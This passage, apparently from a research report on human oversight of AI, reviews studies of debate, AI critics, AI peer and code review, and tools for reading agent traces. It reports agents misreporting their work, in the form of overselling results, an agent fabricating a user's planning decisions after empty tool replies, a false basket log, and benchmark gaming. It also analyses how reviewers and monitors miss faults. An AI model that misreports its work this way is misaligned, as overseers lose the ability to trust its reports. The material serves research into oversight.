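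But the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right only half the time. A real assistant gives its own answer, which is usually right. In practice, debate therefore has to beat a much more reliable adviser than the one in these experiments. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such method had done so with human judges and a modern frontier model.

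Other studies replaced the human judges with weaker language models. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had no consistent overall advantage over an adviser that chose which side to argue. Judges did better with debate when the model's preferred answer was wrong, but worse when it was right. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that making the debaters more capable did not change the judges' success rate, but more capable judges did better. However, they kept the questions equally difficult throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

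### Questioning an unreliable model

A reviewer can also question the model directly. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2022) reports an experiment with this approach on tasks where the model did better than most participants but was still often wrong. One task used difficult exam questions. The other gave participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. In both tasks, participants could ask the model anything before answering.

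People using the chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points, and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. This suggested that people could get reliable answers from an unreliable model that they couldn't easily check. The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions. The researchers left out one person from each task who had done far better than the others without help, because the experiment was about people who know less than the model.

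Recchia and colleagues ran a larger test designed to make participants' prior knowledge less useful. In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Every question had two possible answers. The chatbot's answers, recorded beforehand, were right on three of the four questions. Participants first guessed alone and then questioned the chatbot. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Half of the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before the conversation, much like a debate with one turn on each side.

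Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its recorded answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others scored 69%, but the arguments had no significant benefit in the planned tests.

The arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong. Participants who had read them moved less towards its answer and were right significantly more often on those questions. This analysis was exploratory and not specified in advance, so the finding needs replicating. It also fits the results with model judges, although in this study the arguments did not measurably hurt when the chatbot was right.

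In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw the answer and reasoning of a model that was again right 75% of the time. Half also received the model's list of points to research. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help a layperson, so better suggestions might have worked. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%.

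The 106 freelancers spent about 1,700 hours on research, at 20 minutes a question, and did no better than if they had accepted every answer unread. On average, the research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who confirmed one true detail in a wrong answer may have come to trust the whole answer.

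Questioning the chatbot may have contributed less to Anthropic's result than it seemed. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered an exam question correctly had sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average) than those who got it wrong (5.6). A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's.

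That strategy can beat both parties without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 65% of every kind. The person gets the known 30% right and accepts the model's answer on the rest, for a total of

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.755

This is about 10 points better than the model alone. The gain comes entirely from what the person already knew, so it shrinks as models learn more.

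The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions could have led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. It also does not explain the other half of the experiment, the questions about stories, where message counts had no relation to accuracy. On those questions, people may have combined their own reading with the model's ability to search a text they had no time to finish.

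### Why deferring to the model is the benchmark

If people with a critic are less accurate than the model alone, their work has made the answers worse. Let a be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and f the share of those correct answers that the person wrongly rejects. With only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one automatically picks the right one. The person's accuracy is then

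a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d

Accepting everything gives an accuracy of a. Review improves on that only if

(1 − a) × d > a × f

When the model is right 75% of the time, review improves accuracy only if the detection rate, d, is more than three times the false rejection rate, f. In Recchia's first study, the chatbot's recorded answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases, and participants still gave the right answer in 72 of them, so d was 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of the chatbot's correct answers. Since d was only about twice f, they lost more correct answers than they gained by catching errors.

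Even the 37.5% figure overstates how well participants' questioning worked. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot switched to the right answer during the conversation and did not clearly contradict itself later. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the chatbot's replies. The other 12 included cases of slips and prior knowledge.

The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. At 98% accuracy, d must be more than 49 times f, so a reviewer who recognises 80% of faults must reject fewer than about 1.6% of sound outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in a review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues discuss. Combining people with AI usually gave worse results than using the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but usually gave better results than either alone when the people were better.

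Accuracy is a fair test when missed faults and false alarms do about equal harm, as they may in labels used to train a model. Otherwise it can mislead. Someone who accepts every output catches no faults and so provides no oversight. If a missed fault exposes customers' data and a false alarm only takes a second look, a reviewer can lower overall accuracy and still be worth employing. A critic should therefore lead to less total harm from mistakes than accepting every output would, counting the time spent on false alarms.

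### AI reviews at a scientific conference

AAAI, a large AI research conference, tried AI critics on real submissions in late 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers added one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. The system produced all the reviews in under a day, at less than $1 per paper.

The AI system examined each paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted, criticised and revised its review. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper still had at least two human reviewers in the first round.

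The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw the decisions. Of those who assessed the AI reviews, 54% found them useful and 20% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews above human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasised minor issues.

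Responding was optional, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented. Authors were more favourable to the AI reviews than the other groups were, perhaps partly because a human reviewer could recommend rejecting their paper and the AI could not.

Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. They may have used their own judgement, or the AI review may have contained little that mattered.

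These answers don't measure how many errors the system found, so Biswas and colleagues had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers. The full system identified 64% of them, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single instruction to review the paper. It found 76% of the errors in correctness but 45% of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53%, so the final review left out some errors that the system had already found.

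The comparison shows that reviewing in stages works better than using a single prompt, but it does not show that the AI finds more errors than people do. One language model planted the errors and another judged whether each review had identified them, so the test may favour errors that such models recognise easily. The test also counts only errors found, not false alarms, although survey respondents complained about mistakes and excessive length.

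At this scale, long AI reviews take a lot of time to read. If one person spent ten minutes on each, the reading would take about 3,800 hours in total, and several people handle every paper. The AI reviews cost little to produce, but they added to the human work because they replaced no human reviews.

### AI and human comments on code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares what happened to comments by people and by AI agents in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. Some comments included exact replacement code, so the researchers could check whether developers adopted it.

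Developers adopted 56.5% of the suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. But the agents made 88,011 suggestions, compared with 25,673 from people, so each group had around 14,500 adopted. Developers had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they used, compared with fewer than two suggestions from people.

Adoption does not measure error detection. A developer may accept a harmless change of style, or ignore a correct warning because it comes from a bot. The researchers examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. Of these, 29% were wrong. In another 24%, the developer fixed the code differently, so the AI had probably pointed to a real problem. The sample provides little evidence about suggestions that nobody answered, and at least 85% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended after its first comment.

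People and agents also commented on different things. More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested improvements or reported defects. People asked more questions about what the code was for, which made up 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. An AI critic that never asks such questions cannot solve the lost-intent problem.

The projects differed in many ways that could affect adoption, and some people probably used AI to write comments under their own names. The results are still a reason not to count AI comments as extra review capacity. Each comment also adds a little work for the person who has to judge it.

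### When a critic supports judgement and when it steers it

A critic can raise detection on the faults it flags and lower it on the rest. Let g be the share of faulty outputs in which the critic points to the real fault. Reviewers recognise a share h of those and a share u of the faulty outputs where the critic misses it. Their detection rate is

d = g × h + (1 − g) × u

Suppose reviewers working alone recognise 80% of faults. A critic flags 70% of faults, and reviewers accept 95% of its correct flags. If reviewers still recognise 80% of the faults the critic misses, they catch 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 90.5% of all faults. If they relax when the critic flags nothing, and recognise only 40% of the faults it misses, they catch 78.5%, slightly fewer than without the critic. If they check only what the critic flags, they catch 66.5%.

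In the first case the critic supports the reviewers' judgement, and in the second it directs their attention. In the third it replaces their search for faults, although they still decide what to do about each warning. At the software company where human review coverage fell while AI review grew, the AI tool had replaced human review entirely for changes that nobody opened.

Asking participants for their own opinion first did not keep them from deferring to the chatbot in Recchia's experiments. They gave the chatbot's recorded answer an average probability of about 53% before the conversation and 81% afterwards. Most knew little about the questions, so they had no strong opinion to defend. An experienced engineer might defer less. Showing arguments for both answers was the more promising safeguard in those experiments, because it made people less willing to follow the chatbot when it was wrong.

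When a reviewer sees the critic's findings could also matter. A reviewer who starts from a completed list, as OpenAI's contractors did, may spend the available time editing it. A reviewer who searches first and then opens the list can add the critic's findings to their own. The second approach takes longer, and an experiment would be needed to show whether it catches more faults per hour.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that whoever writes a critique should not alone turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject. They propose that someone else first check whether the evidence supports the critique, and that the people affected be able to challenge it. This is a position paper on peer review, whether by humans or AI, and it includes no experiment testing the proposal.

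The argument is strongest for questions such as novelty, where the correct answer isn't available when the decision has to be made. It is weaker for a bug that a reviewer can reproduce by running the code. Checking every critique a second time would also use up the time the critic was supposed to save, so a team might reserve second checks for critiques that could change an important decision.

An organisation can test whether a critic steers its reviewers by planting faults that the critic is known to miss and adding convincing but false warnings to sound outputs. It can compare reviewers who see the critic's comments with reviewers who have the same time but no critic. If the reviewers with the critic catch fewer of the faults it misses, that would show that the critic has made them less careful, even if they catch more faults overall.

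## Tools for reading long records of agent work

An AI critic usually comments on a finished output, such as a function or a paper. An agent that has worked for hours also leaves a trace, or record of its work, and some faults appear only there. Few reviewers have time to read a whole trace, so developers have built tools that summarise it, link statements to their supporting evidence, or search thousands of traces at once.

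### What the final answer hides

A trace usually contains the user's request, the agent's plan and reasoning, every command or click, and the results, such as error messages, web pages and screenshots. If the agent delegated work to sub-agents, the trace also includes their instructions and records. Some of this material records events directly and some is the model's description of them, and the two can conflict. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a user who ordered a pizza and side dishes through an agent. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the user believed the log, but the browser showed only two.

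Traces can also be very long. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) examine a run in which an agent had to research a machine-learning question and write a paper about it. The agent made 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours. A reviewer could not tell from the finished paper alone how the agents had spent their effort. The trace showed mostly operational work and manuscript writing, with little sign of a sustained period of developing hypotheses.

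Short answers can hide just as much. Suppose an agent calculates how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, cannot find the price of a child's ticket, and estimates one. The total it reports doesn't show that one of the prices was a guess. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a similar problem in software, where the tests pass and the change is compact, but the reviewer may never have seen the riskiest decisions behind it. A formal proof can let a reviewer judge whether a result is true without reading the trace, but it doesn't show whether the agent deleted somebody's files along the way.

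### Errors missed in a detailed trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of how people check an agent's work. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for watching and correcting an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

The first study tested the existing interface, which listed the agent's plan, described each action, summarised groups of actions, and showed screenshots and a live view of the browser. Participants ran three tasks at the same time: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe website, and working out the saving from aquarium passes for a family of four.

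Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 ended with a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none arrived at the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

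These figures are not detection rates, because participants could also steer the agent, and one saw an error but considered the result good enough. But they show that a reviewer can miss a fault even when it is written on the screen. Participants found the descriptions long, repetitive and hard to return to after doing something else. Four concentrated on the final result instead of the trace, and another four checked further only if something in the result looked wrong. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

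### Flowcharts, citations and specifications

The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a trace. In each design, clicking an item showed the relevant screenshots with the important part highlighted, and the full trace stayed available.

- **Flowchart.** Boxes showed the agent's main actions, and arrows showed their order.
- **Citation.** A short text justified the answer and outlined the process, with links from its statements to the evidence.
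- **Specification.** A checklist showed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the search covered Fridays. For a museum membership, one assumption might be that the family brings no guests.

Participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study, judged the agent's finished answers to factual questions. Each design had its own three questions, of which the agent had answered two incorrectly and one correctly.

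| Design | Faulty answers recognised | Sound answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification had the highest detection rate, but each design was tested on only two faulty answers, so differences between the questions may explain the gap. The times are also hard to interpret, because citation was the fastest design on faulty answers but the slowest on sound ones, and each design had only one sound question. It is therefore unknown which design catches the most faults per hour.

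Six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by explaining that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it makes the plan easy to follow but hides how well the agent carried out each step. For example, it can show that the agent visited the right website but not that it then read the wrong line.

Because the specification left out the process, some participants found it disconnected from what the agent had done, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other designs. When eight participants ranked all the displays by how well they supported checking, the original verbose trace had the best average rank. When all 12 ranked them by general preference, it had the worst average rank, although individual rankings varied widely.

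### A faster interface that found no more errors

For the third study, the researchers put the specification and the full trace on one screen. The interface marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not settled it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a mark scrolled to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the original. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

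Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, with a small correction for sample size. When participants recognised a faulty answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The spread (the standard deviation) was about 62 seconds, so

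g = (230 − 271) / 62 × 0.97 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means the new interface was faster. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, an effect of 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. The published percentages and averages also make it possible to work out how many answers of each kind participants got right:

| | Original interface | New interface |
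|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Sound answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when accepting a sound answer | 208 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing a fault (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. The time saved was mostly on faulty answers, which would make up only 2% of the queue in the running example. If reviewers in that example recognised 4.8 faulty outputs a day and saved 41 seconds on each, the team would save about three minutes a day.

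The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a reviewer who feels certain is less likely to ask a colleague or take a second look. When participants missed a fault, they were more confident in their verdict with the new interface (g = 0.85), possibly because the researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick next to that requirement.

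With so few participants, none of the estimates is precise. The 95% range for the effect on time runs from a large improvement (−1.54) to a slight slowdown (0.12). For accuracy, it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the study can't rule out that the new interface made people considerably better or worse at judging answers. The range for confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero, and the study made several comparisons, any of which could have produced a striking result by chance.

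Small studies like these can show that a problem exists and how it arises. If one participant believes a false log entry, we know that people can make this mistake. Estimating how often reviewers make such mistakes, or how much an interface helps, would take far more people and tasks. It would also take software-generated summaries, which may contain mistakes that the hand-made ones did not.

### When people decide to check

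*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) treats overreliance as a choice. On its account, people check an AI's answer when avoiding a possible error is worth the effort of checking. If verifying an explanation takes as long as doing the original task, they have little reason to check.

This is the same comparison as the threshold in routing, except that each reviewer makes it privately and by intuition. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, expects to find the error 80% of the time, and would lose 30 minutes if the error went unnoticed. Checking saves an expected 0.2 × 0.8 × 30 = 4.8 minutes. The reviewer will skip a trace that takes eight minutes to read, but may use an interface that cuts the check to four.

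A reading tool can also discourage checking. If a tidy checklist makes the same answer look only 10% likely to be wrong, checking is worth only 2.4 minutes, so the reviewer skips the four-minute check too. The third Microsoft study found signs of both effects: participants recognized errors faster but were more confident in wrong answers. Because they had to judge every answer, the study could not measure whether people given a quicker check would look at work they would otherwise accept unread, which could be the main benefit. Several participants wanted a less demanding way to check because they would not make such an effort in everyday life.

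*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 professional developers, 12 of whom used software agents every day. These developers also described saving effort when overseeing agents. Their oversight took four forms: configuring the agent before giving it a task, working out a plan with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Much of their oversight therefore took place before there was a finished trace to read.

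The developers reported difficulty reviewing the code, among other difficulties, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the overall approach efficient but not perfect. The developers' accounts don't measure what they actually inspect, and 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company. The researchers deliberately chose experienced, heavy users, and expect less experienced people to have more difficulty.

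Relying on tests alone can be a mistake, though it saves the most reading. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines code that AI models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a model has fixed a real software problem. Project maintainers reviewed changes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. METR cautions that the models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. Even so, a reviewer who checked only the test results would have approved those changes without revision.

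### Searching many traces with Docent

Some questions concern a whole collection of traces, such as how often an agent claims to have run tests that it never ran. Docent, a tool from the AI research organisation Transluce, has a language model read each trace and answer the question. A user begins with a plain description, for example "cases where the agent repeatedly calls a missing utility". In the original workflow, as Transluce describes it, the software then does the following:

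1. It samples some traces and drafts a rubric, which is a precise definition of the behaviour with a procedure for deciding whether a trace contains it.
2. It asks the user about unclear cases and revises the rubric.
3. A language model, the judge, applies the rubric to every trace separately. It returns "match" or "no match" and an explanation, with links to the passages it relied on.
4. The user counts the matches and opens the ones worth reading.

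A further model call can sort the matches into groups, such as failures with the same cause. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports using Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to search 2,184 traces for six kinds of behaviour, including attempts to game a benchmark.

Transluce now recommends having a coding agent set up this kind of search. The agent turns the user's question into a short program, which Docent displays as a series of steps. Some steps select or count traces, and others have a model read them. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) explains that coding agents can misread data or pick convenient examples, and that these mistakes are not apparent in the final report. The user can therefore inspect the steps and approve the reading steps before they run. This means the user also oversees the coding agent, but only has to read its plan instead of its full trace.

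The judge's verdicts also need checking, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding sessions, shows how this can be done. One of its rubrics defines "overselling" as giving the user a materially better impression of the work than the evidence in the trace supports. The judge must list the agent's claims, look for evidence for each one, and discard cases such as honest estimates. The researchers ran the rubrics on 100 random sessions, spot-checked cases the judge had called severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set they had labelled by hand. They also had a second model argue against every severe verdict. The final judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions.

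Most of this checking was meant to prevent false alarms in severe cases. It provides much less information about severe cases that the judge missed. At the judge's reported rate of 1.8%, a random sample of 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases. To estimate the misses, people would have to read a sample of the sessions that the judge passed. Even if they read 300 and found no severe cases, up to 1% of passed sessions could still be severe, which is more than half the reported rate.

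Several judges can agree and still be wrong, because models can share the same mistake. Pilditch and colleagues therefore distinguish agreement from validity, which has to be checked against a correct answer, usually an expert's. This check is difficult for behaviours that are hard to define. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, for example, people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

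Transluce's *Analysis Plans* warns that a model asked to compare two traces will probably report a difference even if there is no valid one. It is safer to have the model assess each trace separately and then compare the results.

### A fault that disappears from the summary

One session in the coding study shows how a summary can leave out a fault that is obvious in the trace. A user had started a planning process in which an agent was supposed to ask questions and save the answers to a file, and other agents would later treat those answers as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken. All 16 times the agent used it, it returned confirmation that the user had answered, but not the answer itself.

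After each empty reply, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice the user had supposedly made, such as merging changes automatically. It then wrote the choices to the file and presented a summary listing a dozen product decisions. The user caught the error only because they remembered never being asked.

A colleague reviewing the plan would have had no such memory. Every item in the summary was clear and plausible, and none showed that there had been empty replies. The first empty reply in the trace would have revealed the problem. Asking a separate model to summarise the trace might not have helped, because the agent's reasoning repeatedly mentioned the user's choices, while the evidence against them was a blank space after a colon.

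A summary filters what a reviewer sees, much as a router does, but the filtering is harder to notice. A router leaves a list of unread outputs that an organisation can sample for audit. When reviewers read summaries, the records can show that every output was reviewed even though no one has seen the passages the summaries left out.

This doesn't mean that summaries always reduce the share of faults caught. Suppose the team in the running example reads summaries that take two minutes each instead of outputs that take six. It can cover 900 of the 1,000 outputs. If half the faults remain visible in the summaries, and reviewers recognise 80% of those they can see, then

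share of faults caught = 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

That is better than the 24% the team catches by reading 300 full outputs, but the result would be worse if fewer than a third of the faults remained visible. With half of them visible, adding reviewers could not raise the share above 40% unless somebody opened the originals.

Links to evidence only partly solve this, because a link can support a statement in the summary but cannot show what the summary omits. Transluce also explains that when one step in Docent summarises traces and the next groups the summaries, the second step can cite only the summaries, not the original traces. Transluce recommends this approach when there are too many long traces to process together, even though a fault omitted in the first step cannot appear in the groups.

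Ordinary software can extract some facts from a record without a summarising model. Transect, the open-source tool that Pilditch and colleagues built for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluators and others, does this for recorded events such as messages from the operator, and places them on a timeline next to labels written by a model. Users can add their own extractors, and one that counted empty replies would have returned 16 for the planning session. The model's labels need more careful reading, because Transect labels sub-agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did.

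An organisation can also measure how much its summaries leave out by running the summariser on traces with known faults and counting how many of those faults a careful reader could find in the summaries. If a careful reader could find only 20 of 50, reviewers who read only the summaries will miss at least 30, however attentive they are. As with planted errors, the result applies only to the kinds of fault included in the test, so people also need to read a random sample of full traces, or at least long stretches of them when a single trace would take weeks to read.

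## Adding reviewers, time and training

Even with critics and reading tools, a person still makes the final judgement. An organisation can therefore also add human effort, such as a second reader for each output, more time per check, or reviewers who know more. How many more faults this catches depends on why reviewers miss them now.

### A second reader

Suppose two people each recognise 80% of the faulty outputs they read, and the team rejects an output if either of them objects. If their misses are independent, the second reader overlooks only a fifth of the faults that the first overlooked. Together they find

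1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

Now suppose that 10% of the faults are invisible to both. Each reader still finds 80 faults in every 100, but all of them come from the 90 visible ones, so each misses one visible fault in nine. Both miss the same visible fault 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81 of the time, and together they find

0.9 × (1 − 1/81) ≈ 0.89

The second reader now adds 9 percentage points instead of 16. A third would add only one point, and no number of readers could get past 90%.

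Readers with the same training tend to miss the same faults because they have learned to look for the same things. Two web developers who have never heard of a certain kind of attack will both approve code that is open to it. A second reader with a different background can catch much more. If each of two readers cannot spot a different 10% of faults and finds eight in nine of the rest, together they find about 97%.

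People and software can also miss the same problems. In Anthropic's test, the testers were even less likely to refuse a dangerous command that the company's classifier let through than one it blocked.

Comparing two readers' lists does not reveal the faults that neither reader can see. Suppose there are 100 faults, including ten that neither can see. Each reader finds 80, and 71 appear on both lists. The second reader has therefore found 71 of the first reader's 80, or 89%. If the second reader found 89% of all faults, their 80 would imply a total of about 90 (80 / 0.89), which leaves out the ten that neither can see. To find those, the team needs an outside specialist or planted faults of a kind its own reviewers did not invent.

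Adding a second reader also increases false alarms. If each reader independently rejects 5% of sound outputs, and one objection is enough to reject, the pair rejects almost 10%. Requiring both to object would prevent this increase, but would cut detection to 64% if misses are independent. A third person can settle disagreements, but this takes more time.

For a team that cannot read everything, a second reading also uses time that could go to a first reading of something else. If the team in the running example gets another 1,800 minutes a day, rereading its random 300 outputs raises the number of faults it catches from 4.8 to between 5.3 and 5.8, while reading 300 new outputs raises it to 9.6. With the router from the earlier example, the two options are much closer, because 16 of the 20 faults are already among the 300 outputs that people read. A second reading of those outputs finds another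 1.4 to 2.6 faults, and a first reading of 300 of the other 700 finds about 1.4.

### More time for each check

On Bartolucci and Vivo's error curve, with the invented values used earlier, lengthening a review from half an hour to an hour raises the share of errors caught from 67% to 80%. A second hour adds three points, and the share never exceeds 83.3%, however long the review lasts. Two people with the same blind spots who each search independently for half an hour catch exactly as many errors as one person in an hour. A second reader is better than more time only if that reader brings fresh attention or different knowledge.

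Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used data from the US patent office to study review time in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, and decides whether an invention is new and not obvious. The office sets the number of hours it expects an examiner to spend on an application, and most promotions cut that number by 10% to 15%. For inventions in artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest.

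Frakes and Wasserman compared the decisions of about 9,000 patent examiners before and after promotion, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Because each examiner is compared with themselves, the results can't be explained by lenient examiners getting promoted more often. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical field at random, so promoted examiners should not have received better ones.

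As patent examiners rose from the lowest grade to the highest, their time per application fell by about half and their grant rate rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. They also appeared to search less, as the share of cited prior art that came from them rather than the applicant fell by two to five percentage points. They relied less on rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner usually has to combine several documents. Other kinds of rejection did not decline comparably.

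Granting more patents does harm only if the extra ones are invalid, and decisions by foreign patent offices suggest that these were worse than average. Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose applicants had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved 44% of these inventions. The rate was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at the highest grade than for those granted by examiners at the lowest, though foreign approval is only a rough measure of validity.

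Promotion to the top grades also lets examiners sign off their own decisions, so they may grant more because nobody checks them. But grants also rose after earlier promotions that brought no such right. Within a grade, the grant rate eventually fell over the years, then jumped at the next promotion, so examiners don't seem to become steadily more lenient with age. Frakes and Wasserman think examiners may learn to build better rejections, then lose the time to use that skill. Supervisors could still have informally relaxed their checks. Frakes and Wasserman also caution that the effects of experience and promotion are hard to separate, especially at lower grades, which examiners leave quickly.

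Rejections seem to have fallen by a smaller proportion than review time. If an examiner at the highest grade rejects 30 of every 100 applications (the average for the whole office was 32), the same examiner would reject 40 to 49 with twice the hours. Halving the time therefore reduced rejections by between a quarter and two-fifths. This is what one would expect if examiners find more in the first hours of a review than in the last.

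How far this carries over to AI outputs depends partly on what happens when time runs out. By law, a US examiner who cannot give a reason for rejection has to grant the patent. A code reviewer who approves anything they find no fault with is in a similar position. If the reviewer must instead justify an approval, time pressure might lead to delays or more rejections. The size of the effect is even less certain to carry over, since halving a 40-hour examination may have a very different effect from halving a six-minute check. The drop in obviousness rejections is probably the most useful guide, and it suggests that extra time helps most with faults that a reviewer can see only by combining several pieces of evidence, such as a claim in an agent's report and an empty reply hundreds of lines earlier in its trace.

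### How people lose the skill to review

More time does not help reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise a fault. Automation may weaken that knowledge, as *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But operators who no longer run the process lose their skill at it, because people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators also have to take over when something unusual has happened, which requires more skill than usual.

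The first people to monitor an automated plant had once run it by hand and could draw on that experience. Bainbridge pointed out that later operators would lack it. She also doubted that an operator could check the decisions of a computer installed because it made better decisions than people. At best, the operator could judge whether they looked acceptable.

The argument about knowledge applies to people who review AI outputs, but the argument about manual skill does not apply to someone reviewing a legal draft, who never has to stabilize an industrial plant within seconds. A developer who has not tracked down a database fault for two years, for example, may no longer think of the right question to ask about an agent's database code.

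In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend the argument to agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand their work to an agent have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and doubt a first answer. They also lose track of what the agent is doing, so they are poorly prepared when they have to step in. Training models on reviewers' approvals could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work, and tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, models will learn to produce more of it.

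This position paper relies on other studies, which report loss of skill, weaker critical thinking and reduced vigilance among people who use AI for long periods. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, but this does not show that reviewers miss more faults in an agent's work. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study of its own engineers that also raised maintaining technical expertise as an open question. An organisation could measure the effect on its own staff by having them look for planted faults without AI help every few months. If detection rates fell only among staff who no longer do any of the work themselves, loss of practice would be the likely reason.

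Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their reply gives reasons why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't address how much skill people will have lost by the time they adapt.

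### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy:

- Make people think at important moments, for example by asking for their own verdict before they see the agent's recommendation.
- Ask for fewer and better-chosen decisions, by letting the agent act alone within set limits and grouping related actions into one review.
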